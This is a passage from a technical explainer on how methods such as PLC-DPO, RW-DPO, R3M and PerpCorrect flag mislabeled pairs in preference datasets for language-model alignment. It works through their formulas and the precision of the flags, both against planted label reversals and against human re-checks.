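$$z = \frac{m-\mu}{\sqrt{v}}$$

They then divide the pair's training signal among three states. "Clean" means the recorded label is right, "flipped" means it is backwards, and "tied" means the pair gives no clear direction. The scores for the three states are

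$$\ell_{\text{clean}} = b_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\text{flip}} = b_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = b_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

The constants $b$ set how much the method favors each state before it sees the margin. In the default settings, $\tau_1$ is 0.55 and $\tau_2$ is 1.15. To turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, the method exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

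$$q_s = \frac{e^{\ell_s}}{e^{\ell_{\text{clean}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{flip}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{tie}}}}$$

The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, and the flipped weight multiplies the loss with the label reversed. The tied weight multiplies $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is smallest at a margin of zero. The sum of these three terms is the corrected loss. The method mixes it with the ordinary loss:

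$$\text{loss} = (1-\gamma C)\,L_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma C\,L_{\text{corrected}}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{\max_s q_s - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{0.8}$$

$C$ measures how clearly one state dominates. The factor γ is zero during the warm-up and later rises to 0.85. The following weights assume that the three constants $b$ are equal and γ has reached its maximum:

| Standardized margin | Clean | Flipped | Tied | Share of the corrected loss |
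|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 53% |
| −2 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 84% |

With equal constants, the tied state never has the highest weight. At $z = 0$ all three weights are equal, and the pair trains with the ordinary DPO loss. In Cho and colleagues' measurements on MultiPref, the tied weight was only slightly higher for close pairs, averaging 0.10 when most annotators had chosen a tie and 0.08 when they had agreed unanimously.

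Subtracting the mean has a larger effect on the flags. Suppose the margins have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A pair with a margin of zero has a $z$ of −0.5, so its flipped weight is 0.70 even though the policy doesn't contradict its label. With equal constants, every pair with a below-average margin is weighted towards "flipped", which is about half the data if the margins are symmetric. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in one test, the average flipped weight was 0.265.

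They warn that the weights are not "a ground-truth audit of the dataset". A high flipped weight means that, given the current margins, training on the reversed label is the best-supported step. This can be a useful training rule even when many of the individual labels are right, but exporting the weights as a list of errors would be a different use.

### RW-DPO: full weight unless the policy strongly disagrees

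RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, divides each margin by the spread of the margins but doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative $z$ always means that the policy contradicts the label. They measure the spread $s$ as the median distance of the margins from their median, multiplied by 1.4826. For a bell curve this equals the standard deviation, but a few extreme margins hardly affect it. When training language models, they calculate it from the latest 2,000 margins.

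Each pair has a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which changes the probability of the recorded label to

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

This is the formula for uniform noise with a separate value for each pair. At $w = 1$ the pair trains as in plain DPO, at $w = 0.5$ it has no influence, and at $w = 0$ it trains with its label reversed. RE-PO uses the same expression with the annotator's reliability in place of $w$, so its $q$ of 0.31 is not comparable with an RW-DPO weight of 0.31.

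The method keeps $w$ at 1 for every pair with a $z$ of zero or above. For a negative $z$, the published update can be rearranged as

$$w_{\text{new}} = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{h}{1+h}\cdot\frac{1}{1-e^{-|z|}}\right\}, \qquad h = (e^{c}-1)\,\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{\log w_{\text{old}}}{\log w_{\text{sat}}}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is the cut at which the weight starts to fall, and $w_{\text{sat}}$ determines whether it can reach zero. On the first pass $w_{\text{old}}$ is 1, and the update becomes

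$$w = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-|z|}}\right\}.$$

The weight falls below 1 exactly when $z$ is below $-c$. Luo and colleagues set $c = 0.85$ for their language model, which makes the numerator 0.573. At $z = -2$ the denominator is 0.865, so the weight is 0.66. At $z = -0.5$ the ratio is 1.46, so the weight stays at 1.

Repeating the update at the same margin lowers the weight further, by an amount that depends on $w_{\text{sat}}$. With $w_{\text{sat}}$ at 0.005, the value used for the language model, the weight of the pair at −2 settles at 0.64. Even the most strongly contradicted pairs stop at 0.54, so RW-DPO reverses none of them. With $w_{\text{sat}}$ at 0.3, the weight of the pair at −2 falls from 0.66 to 0.54, 0.46, 0.37, 0.22 and finally 0, which reverses its label. Luo and colleagues prefer the cautious setting for language models because flipped pairs are harder to identify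 from margins there than in simulations.

For a pair with a raw margin near zero and a weight of $w$, the push in RW-DPO is $2w - 1$ times as strong as in plain DPO. A weight of 0.64 reduces the push to 28% of its plain DPO strength, and a weight of 0.54 reduces it to 8%. RW-DPO can therefore remove most of a pair's influence without ever reversing it.

### What other methods assign to a pair

R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds an offset to each pair's margin:

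$$\delta = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)-m,\; 0\right\}$$

R3M flags a pair by giving it a positive offset. When λ is 0.9, this happens to pairs with a margin below −2.2. A pair with a margin of −5.86 would get an offset of 3.66, which brings the sum of the two to −2.2. R3M can mark a pair as a clear outlier this way while barely reducing its influence on training. In this example, the weight on the pair's gradient falls only from 0.997 to 0.9, and the gradient still favors the recorded label.

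R3M uses a fixed cut-off on raw margins, so the share of pairs it flags depends on λ and the scale of the margins as well as on the labels. Bukharin and colleagues found positive offsets for 1.2% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 10.8% of pairs in a dataset of summary comparisons, and they suggest that the summaries may have noisier labels. But Wang and colleagues' reward models scored the rejected response higher in a larger share of HH-RLHF pairs than of summary pairs. The R3M shares are therefore weak evidence about which dataset is noisier.

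FA-DPO (Xu and colleagues) uses logistic regression to predict a flip probability ε for each pair, which doesn't depend on which response is labeled as preferred. The pair's training update is the same as in RE-PO with a reliability of $1-\varepsilon$, and it reverses direction when ε exceeds 0.5.

Luo and colleagues also compare two methods that never reverse a label. ROPO learns a weight for each pair and can discard a pair. Hölder-DPO uses a loss in which the most extreme pairs lose their influence, and it uses that property to locate mislabeled pairs.

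| Method | Output for a single pair | Strongest effect on a contradicted pair |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Probability that the label is correct | Almost no influence, unless the annotator's reliability is below 0.5 |
| PLC-DPO | Clean, flipped and tied weights | Mostly trains with the label reversed |
| RW-DPO | Reliability weight from 0 to 1 | Almost no influence, or full reversal with a higher $w_{\text{sat}}$ |
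| R3M | Offset added to the margin | Limited push towards the recorded label |
| FA-DPO | Flip probability predicted from features | Reversed push if the probability exceeds 0.5 |
| ROPO | Weight of zero or more | Removal |
| Hölder-DPO | Influence set by the shape of the loss | Almost no influence |

These outputs are on different scales, so each method needs its own cutoff. A developer who wants a list of suspect pairs also has to choose when to record the values, because most change throughout training.

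### When early mistakes shape later flags

These methods let the policy's current judgment affect what it learns next, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. This is known as self-confirmation. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in length, and 60 of the labels favor the longer response. Plain DPO would settle where the longer response has a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of 0.4. But once the policy leans towards longer responses, it contradicts the other 40 labels. If the method cuts the push from those 40 pairs to a third, the probability settles at

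$$\frac{60}{60 + 40/3} = 0.82,$$

and the margin rises to 1.5. The 40 pairs now look much more suspicious, although nobody has learned anything new about their labels.

Luo and colleagues' proofs require the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. If a minority of errors is concentrated on pairs that share a feature, plain DPO can learn the wrong direction, and RW-DPO will then stay close to it. The error bounds also loosen with each pass, so they don't show that repeating the procedure corrects a bad start.

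Cao and colleagues mention a related failure, in which a badly misaligned starting model assigns high confidence to wrong labels. This is less of a danger at the start of DPO, because every implicit margin is zero however bad the model is. RE-PO also works with training objectives that have no reference model, and with those objectives the starting model's preferences directly affect the first estimates.

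The usual safeguard is a warm-up. PLC-DPO's default settings and RW-DPO's language-model runs both use plain DPO for the first 7% of updates. FA-DPO instead warms up by training its flip predictor before alternating between training the predictor and the policy. Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with and without this warm-up, using HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better chosen responses, with 20% of the labels reversed. The policy ranked 97–99% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

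Cho and colleagues tested whether PLC-DPO's early flags were locking in mistakes by extending its warm-up from 7% to 30%. With 20% of the labels reversed, the AUC of the flipped weights changed only from 0.731 to 0.734. That is reassuring for random errors, but it provides little evidence about a shared habit like the preference for length in the example, because random errors don't push the policy in a consistent direction. In a one-epoch run, a long warm-up also leaves many pairs unchecked, because the policy sees each pair only once and the method doesn't assess pairs during warm-up.

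Cho and colleagues also use the frozen reference model, which keeps the zero point of the margins from shifting as the policy changes. They note that the margins can still be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors.

PLC-DPO also blocks the gradient from passing through the state weights, so each update treats them as constants. Otherwise the policy could lower its loss by changing a pair's state instead of learning from the pair. The next update still computes new weights from the changed margins, so the slower feedback in the length example can continue.

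Unlike these safeguards, PerpCorrect, an earlier method from 2024, uses outside information about which labels are right. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues first train a separate language model on about 50 pairs with labels known to be correct, then use it to compare the perplexity of the two responses in every other pair. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens (the pieces into which the model divides it). If the chosen response has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label is suspect.

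To choose the cut-off, Kong and colleagues fit two bell curves to the differences in log-perplexity, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels, with means equally far from zero on opposite sides. The cut-off is the point where the curves cross. If the means are −1 and 1, both standard deviations are 1, and 20% of the labels are flipped, the cut-off is 0.69. It is above zero because correct labels are more common, so calling a label wrong requires stronger evidence.

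The 50 trusted pairs establish which direction is right, which the noisy labels alone cannot do. But the two curves still overlap heavily, so Kong and colleagues retrain the model in several rounds. Each round adds the pairs with the most extreme differences and reverses the labels that look most wrong. The model is then again learning partly from its own predictions, and a bias that the 50 pairs don't rule out can grow from round to round.

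## How precise are the flags when the errors are planted?

A reward model contradicts some labels even in a dataset with no flipped pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator's choice is partly random. If annotators pick response A over response B 75% of the time, one label in four favors B, and that label still correctly records what the annotator preferred. If every pair in a dataset has this 75:25 split, a reward model that predicts this split exactly is perfectly calibrated but still contradicts 25% of the labels.

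A pair's true margin $d$ is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. When this margin varies across pairs, the expected share of contradictions is the average of $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ over the pairs.

Now suppose researchers reverse 10% of the labels at random. The best possible model's predictions contradict 75% of the reversed labels and 25% of the others, which comes to 7.5% + 22.5% = 30% of the dataset. Flagging every contradiction gives a precision of 7.5 / 30 = 25%.

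A developer who sees only the labels cannot detect the reversals from the rise from 25% to 30% either. The reversals lower the frequency of each pair's more likely label from 75% to 70%, but the same drop would occur if no pairs were reversed and annotators agreed slightly less often.

### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove how well anyone could do with one label per pair. Suppose someone knows the true margin $d$ and thinks beforehand that the label is equally likely to be reversed or not. The best strategy is to call it reversed if it favors the response with the lower true score. This fails only when the annotator happened to prefer that weaker response. An untouched label then looks reversed, and a reversed one looks fine. The lowest possible error rate is therefore the probability of that unlikely choice:

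$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

| Size of the true margin | Lowest possible error rate, equal odds | Chance that a contradicted label is flipped, 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 45% |
| 3.5 | 0.03 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 94% |

The last column replaces the equal odds with a more realistic flip rate. At a flip rate of ε, the odds that a contradicted label is flipped are

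$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{|d|}.$$

When ε is 10%, these odds are better than even only if the true margin exceeds 2.2. RE-PO has the same cut-off for an annotator whose reliability is 0.9.

In the earlier example dataset, half the pairs have a true margin of 4 and half have a true margin of 0.5. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, flagging every label that contradicts a perfect reward model finds 80% of the reversed pairs with a precision of 31%. Flagging contradictions only among the pairs with a margin of 4 raises precision to 86% but lowers recall to 49%. More training data cannot improve this trade-off, because the model already predicts every true margin exactly.

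Identifying every flipped pair without a mistake is harder still. If $n$ pairs all have a true margin of size $|d|$, the expected number of misjudged labels is about $n e^{-|d|}$, which falls below one only when $|d|$ exceeds $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs the required margin is about 9.9, and each doubling of the dataset adds 0.69. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above $\log n$ are enough. They also prove that if a fixed share of pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of a perfect result goes to zero as the dataset grows.

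Real datasets do not come close to this requirement. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 pairs, so $\log n$ is about 12, and even the pair about the singer's address had a mean margin of only 9.16. A developer who can accept some mistakes can work with much smaller margins. If every margin were 5, the best strategy would misjudge about 130 of 20,000 labels at equal odds.

### Flips on clear pairs in a simulation

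This limit matters little if the errors fall only on clear pairs. Luo and colleagues simulated this case with pairs described by 10 or 50 numerical features, where a pair's true margin is a weighted sum of its features. They drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then reversed 5% or 10% of them, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in absolute value.

| Method | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision |
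|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| RW-DPO | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.99 | 0.151 | 0.35 |
| Mean-shift method | 0.99 | 0.345 | 0.19 |

Trimmed logistic regression, a standard statistical method that leaves out the worst-fitting pairs, was slightly more precise here than RW-DPO. The mean-shift method gives each suspect pair an offset, much as R3M does. PLC-DPO only produces weights, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged if "flipped" had the highest of its three weights.

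All four methods found nearly every flipped pair, so the difference in precision comes from the false flags. The true margins in this simulation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. By the formula above, even a perfect scorer would contradict about 13% of the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO's false-flag rate of 15% is close to that figure. RW-DPO avoids most of these false flags because it keeps pairs with small negative margins at full weight, and ordinary contradictions usually have small margins.

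Less obvious errors were harder for RW-DPO to find. When Luo and colleagues allowed reversals on any pair with a true margin of at least 1.5, RW-DPO had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.83. When they required a margin of at least 4.5, recall rose to 0.98 and precision to 0.94.

They also tested a stricter configuration and counted only the pairs it fully reversed. With errors on pairs above 3.5, it reversed 56% of the flipped pairs, and 99% of its reversals were right. At a threshold of 1.5, its precision was still 98%, but it found only 27% of the errors. Under these conditions, flags can therefore be very precise if the developer accepts that many errors will remain.

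These conditions are favorable in two other ways. The model has the same form as the process that generated the labels, so it can learn the true scores given enough data. Luo and colleagues also chose each method's settings using a validation set with no reversed labels, except in the stricter configuration, which used fixed settings. A developer with one noisy dataset doesn't have a clean validation set.

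### Random flips in a language model's training data

The results were much weaker when Luo and colleagues moved to a real language model. They randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs for two epochs. They ran each setting three times and counted a pair as flagged if RW-DPO gave it less than full weight in the second epoch.

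| Flip rate | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision | Precision at a constant recall of 0.30 and false-flag rate of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

At a flip rate of 10%, the researchers reversed roughly 1,985 labels. RW-DPO flagged about 2,540 pairs, but only about 610 of them had reversed labels. The other 1,930 flagged pairs had their original labels, and nearly 1,400 reversed labels went unflagged.

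Precision doubles from the top of the table to the bottom only because the flip rate rises, not because the method gets better at recognizing errors. Its recall falls slightly and its false-flag rate rises. In the last column, which holds both constant, precision increases by almost the same amount.

In terms of odds, the relation is simple. With recall $R$, false-flag rate $F$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$,

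$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{R}{F}.$$

The ratio $R/F$ is the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a label is flipped. It is 2.5 for the constant rates in the last column. At a flip rate of 5%, the same flags would have a precision of only 12%. Reaching 90% precision at a flip rate of 10% would require a ratio of 81. A method with a recall of 0.30 could then flag no more than about 0.4% of the correct labels.

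This ratio does not depend on the flip rate, so it also allows a fairer comparison with the simulation. In the simulation, RW-DPO's ratio was above 100 for clear-cut flips, but in the language-model runs it was between 2.3 and 2.9.

Several differences contribute to this gap. The language-model flips were random, so many fell on pairs where even a perfect scorer could not identify them. The policy was also far from perfect. After two epochs of RW-DPO on data with planted flips, it agreed with the labels on only 61–64% of unaltered test pairs.

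Accuracy on held-out pairs largely determines how well the simplest rule, flagging every negative margin, works. If accuracy is $A$ and the flips are random, the rule flags a share $A$ of the flipped pairs and a share $1-A$ of the unflipped pairs. With 10% of the labels reversed, an accuracy of 64% gives a precision of 16%, so RW-DPO's stricter cut-off improves on the simple rule. An accuracy of 98% would give a precision of 84%. Xu and colleagues' policies reached about that accuracy on HH_Golden, but its chosen responses are unusually good, so results from it are a poor guide to precision on ordinary preference data.

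Luo and colleagues also ran RW-DPO without planting any errors. It still removed an average of 3% of the pairs' weight, the same rounded figure as when they reversed 10% of the labels. Total down-weighting is therefore a poor indicator of how many labels are wrong.

A second epoch seems to improve precision. Luo and colleagues report a rise from 0.17–0.42 after one epoch to 0.24–0.50 after two, which they attribute to sharper margins. However, their one-epoch results for RW-DPO used a looser cut-off, 0.5 robust standard deviations below zero instead of 0.85, which may explain part of the difference because looser cut-offs usually lower precision. At least in this setup, memorization from the first epoch does not appear to have outweighed the benefit of a better-trained policy.

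### How well PLC-DPO ranks flipped pairs

Cho and colleagues found an AUC of 0.731 for PLC-DPO with 20% of the labels reversed at random, so a reversed pair had a higher flipped weight than an untouched one about 73% of the time. The AUC covers every cut-off and does not change with the proportion of reversed pairs, but it does not give the precision of any particular list of flags.

If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.731 corresponds to a recall of about 38% at a false-flag rate of 12%, and a precision of about 44% when 20% of the labels are flipped. Under the same assumption, RW-DPO's recall and false-flag rate at that flip rate correspond to an AUC of about 0.69. The two methods may therefore rank suspect pairs about equally well, although the figures come from separate experiments.

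The flipped weights of the two groups overlap, with a mean of 0.473 for reversed pairs and 0.197 for untouched pairs. Because untouched pairs were four times as common, they received about 62% of the total flipped weight.

Luo and colleagues obtained a much worse result for PLC-DPO. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share of its correction that fell on reversed pairs almost exactly matched the flip rate. A method that spread its correction at random would do equally well. The corresponding shares for RW-DPO were 26%, 43% and 51%.

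The timing of the measurements may explain much of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights during training, and their standard run lasts one epoch, so each pair's weight was computed before the policy trained on its label. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which had trained on every label twice and may have memorized some of the wrong ones. They took RW-DPO's weights from the second epoch, when the policy had trained on each label only once. Their comparison may therefore understate how well PLC-DPO's weights identify flips during training.

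Detection also depends heavily on where researchers plant the errors. In another test, Cho and colleagues reversed labels on hard pairs and obtained these results with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Share of labels reversed | AUC for hard-pair flips |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.592 |

At 5%, the reversed pairs looked much less suspicious than the untouched ones. Their mean flipped weight was 0.074, compared with 0.275 for the untouched pairs. This could happen if the policy already tended to contradict the original labels of the hard pairs, since reversing those labels would make them match the policy. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong, in which case the reversal corrected them. Cho and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the accuracy of label correction, because the untouched pairs can include natural errors and ambiguous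 cases.

### Evidence for other methods

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) give less direct evidence about individual flags from planted errors in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They report that their method, Hölder-DPO, accurately detects mislabeled pairs in controlled datasets. It estimates the flip rate and identifies the flipped pairs without any trusted labels, which requires assuming that flipped pairs have almost no probability under the true preference model.

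That assumption suits errors on clear pairs but not on close ones. In Hölder-DPO, a flipped pair's influence on the fitted model contains DPO's usual $\sigma(-m)$ and an extra factor:

$$\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of contradicted pairs fades. With $\gamma$ at 1, a flipped pair with a margin of −5 has a factor of 0.007, compared with 0.99 in DPO. A flipped pair with a margin of −0.5 has a factor of 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25. An obvious error therefore has almost no influence on training, while an error on a close pair has nearly as much as any pair can have. Even the true model gives the wrong label on that close pair a probability of 0.38.

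Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on simulated robots, where they knew the true reward of each behavior. They created three kinds of error:

- **Stochastic errors** are more likely when the two behaviors have similar rewards.
- **Myopic errors** come from an annotator who gives too much weight to the last moments of a clip.
- **Irrational errors** reverse the pairs with the largest differences in reward.

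For all three kinds of error, errors were much more common among the pairs that R3M gave an offset than among the rest. The flags therefore help identify several kinds of error, including those on close pairs. But this comparison doesn't show what share of all the errors R3M found, and it covers only one noise level for each kind. For irrational errors, that was the mildest level tested, with 6.25% of the labels reversed.

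Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect by reversing 10–40% of the labels at random, and they judge it by the policies trained on the corrected data. Their method does estimate how many labels remain wrong after correction, based on the overlap between its two fitted bell curves.

In the earlier example with a flip rate of 20%, PerpCorrect's cut-off has a recall of 62% and a precision of 77%. Reversing all the flagged labels would leave about 11% of the dataset mislabeled: 7.6% from missed errors and 3.6% from correct labels wrongly reversed. These figures are only as reliable as the fitted curves. If a group of correctly labeled pairs has unusual perplexities, the calculation may count them as errors. Comparing the flags with the list of planted reversals would check these figures independently.

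### Planted flips and real errors

If annotators err mostly on close pairs, a method with 30% recall on random reversals will have lower recall on the annotators' own errors. Random reversals also don't reproduce the habits annotators share, which can teach a model a consistent wrong preference.

Tests commonly plant errors in 10% to 30% of the pairs. The same flags will be less precise on an unaltered dataset that has fewer errors.

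These tests can also make flags look worse than they are, because the datasets already contained errors before the researchers planted more. If a method flags one of those original errors, the test counts it as a false flag. A planted reversal can also correct a label that was already wrong, and the test then counts the corrected label as an error.

The size of this effect depends on how many labels were already wrong. In the RW-DPO run with 10% of the labels reversed, the measured precision was 24%. If 5% of the original labels were also wrong, and RW-DPO detected them as easily as the planted errors, about 35% of the flagged labels would really be wrong. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, the share would be about 47%. The correction would be smaller if the original errors were mostly on close pairs, because they would be harder to detect.

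Cho and colleagues provide some evidence that flags on unaltered pairs are not purely random. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, 22.9% of the original labels differed from an independent reward model's rankings. PLC-DPO's flipped weights predicted these disagreements with an AUC of 0.779, slightly higher than the 0.731 for planted flips. Some of these pairs may be original labeling errors, but others may be pairs whose responses are similar in quality, or pairs on which the policy and the reward model share a bias. Agreement between the two models cannot distinguish these cases.

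## How often are flags right when people check them?

Someone has to reread a flagged pair to find out whether its label is wrong. Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight outside reward models, then had people judge a small sample of the pairs.

### Eight reward models and three annotators

The eight models were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench. A model supports a label if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

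| Models that support the label | All pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 22.3% |

In one pair with no support, the user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a bed and some toys.

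When all eight models contradict a label, that is weaker evidence of an error than it would be if they made mistakes independently, because they share training data. At least six of them learned from UltraFeedback, and at least five from HH-RLHF itself. Shared training can lead all eight to contradict a correct label, or to support a wrong one that they have memorized. If their mistakes were independent and each model contradicted 25% of correct labels, all eight would contradict only about one correct label in 65,000, and a unanimous contradiction would be nearly conclusive.

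For the human check, Yeh and colleagues randomly drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their choices, which gave 480 judgments. They could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. Their instructions, like the original HH-RLHF ones, did not strictly define "better".

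The annotators' majority verdicts broadly followed the models' votes. From the no-support group to the full-support group, the share of "rejected is better" verdicts fell at every step and the share of "chosen is better" verdicts rose. In the no-support group, the annotators preferred the rejected response in most cases. Fewer than 10% of the pairs in any group received three different answers, but agreement beyond chance was fair to moderate.

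The votes were more reliable for helpfulness than for harmlessness. Many harmlessness pairs in the two middle groups were judged "both are bad", a verdict that a reward model cannot output.

### What the 64% figure means

Yeh and colleagues used the annotators' notes to assign a source of unreliability to the no-support pairs on which the annotators' majority also opposed the recorded label. They attributed 64% of these pairs to human mislabeling. This figure excludes any no-support pairs on which the majority sided with the label, so if there were any, the precision of a unanimous flag is lower than 64%.

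The figure isn't recall either. Yeh and colleagues write at one point that 64% of human mistakes occur in the no-support group, but their table cannot show that, because its percentages for the six sources within that group add up to 100%.

The rounded percentages allow a rough estimate of precision. If each case has a single source, the only total up to 40 that fits them is 33 cases, 21 of them mislabeled. The majority would then have opposed 33 of the 40 labels (83%), close to the 84% that GPT-4 contradicted among Wang and colleagues' lowest-margin pairs. But only 21 of the 40 (53%) would be outright mistakes, and with so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 38% to 67%.

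The sample is much too small to measure recall. If 53% of the no-support labels are mistakes, those mistakes make up about 3.7% of the whole dataset. The group with one to three supporting models is 2.6 times as large, so it would contain as many mistakes if only 20% of its labels were wrong. Finding 8 mistakes in a sample of 40 pairs from that group would be compatible with any error rate from about 10% to 35%. In the full-support group, the error rate could be as high as 7% even if a sample of 40 pairs contained no mistakes, and those mistakes would make up another 2.6% of the dataset.

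The sample also doesn't match the dataset's composition. Harmlessness pairs make up half the sample but only about 30% of the no-support group. The answer options were "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", so the annotators may have known which label they were checking.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues also applied the same six sources to pairs that the majority judged "both are bad" and to pairs from groups in which the annotators often disagreed.

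| Source | No support, and the majority opposed the label | "Both are bad" | Low agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only mislabeling clearly produces a flipped pair. In one example, a user discussing date ideas says board games are a great idea and asks for other activities. The chosen response keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

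Annotators disagree about some pairs because the question is subjective or because they apply different criteria. For example, a user wants more things to do in San Diego, and one response recommends a theme park and the zoo while the other recommends shops and craft beer. Another user asks how to get laundry really clean, and one response starts with a long list of questions while the other gives advice straight away. Annotators will prefer the first if they want a tailored answer and the second if they want a quick one.

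When annotators have different thresholds, they agree about what the responses contain but not about how much it matters. For example, a newcomer to a city asks how to meet people. One response offers to connect the user with another service, and the other cites sociological research. Some annotators would call both bad, while others would find one slightly better. Most such pairs are close pairs, as are many pairs whose responses are both harmful or both irrelevant, such as two that explain how to cheat in an exam.

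Deciding whether a label is a mistake or reflects different criteria takes judgment. In one published example of mislabeling, a user whose friend has lost a relative asks how best to organize a funeral. The chosen response is to contact a funeral service provider, and the rejected one is to find out first what the friend wants. Yeh and colleagues count the label as a mistake because the second response is more respectful, but someone who wanted a direct answer could reasonably prefer the first. If a few of the 21 cases are like this one, the share of outright mistakes falls below half.

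### Checked flags on images and reviews

People have checked far more flags on ordinary classification data than on preference pairs. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and showed the flagged examples to crowd workers. Five workers saw each example and chose the original label, the suggested label, both or neither. A flag counted as right if fewer than three of the five chose the original label.

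By that standard, 51% of the flags were right on average, with a range of 15% to 90% across the ten datasets. The last column below is stricter and counts a flag as right only if most of the workers agreed on the suggested label.

| Dataset | Flags checked | Workers did not uphold the original label | Workers agreed on the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 10% |
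| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |

The film reviews are the most similar to preference pairs because they have only two labels, positive and negative. Workers agreed that the label should be reversed for only 13% of the flagged reviews, and they reached no majority for another 42%. If a developer automatically reversed every flagged label, most of the reversals would lack the workers' support.

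Most of these checks covered only flagged examples, so they don't measure missed errors. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues therefore had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, with one flagged and one unflagged image per class where possible. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones.

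Most of the label errors were in the unflagged images, because there were about eight times as many of them. Flagged errors made up 11% × 41% = 4.5% of all images and unflagged errors 89% × 16% = 14%, which implies a recall of only about a quarter. Northcutt and colleagues had estimated from the flags alone that 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, and the expert review raised the estimate to about 20%.

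These results may not carry over to preferences. An expert who doubts whether a photo shows a missile or a projectile can look up both terms, but has no such reference for deciding whether an answer about laundry should begin with questions. Reward models' predictions also differ from about 30% of held-out labels in HH-RLHF, whereas a good image classifier predicts most labels correctly. This tends to lower the precision of flags, but errors are probably more common in preference data than in these test sets, which tends to raise it.

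Whether a preference label is judged wrong can also depend heavily on who checks it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Two panels of checkers could therefore report quite different precision for the same flags.

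### Cleaned datasets and known bugs

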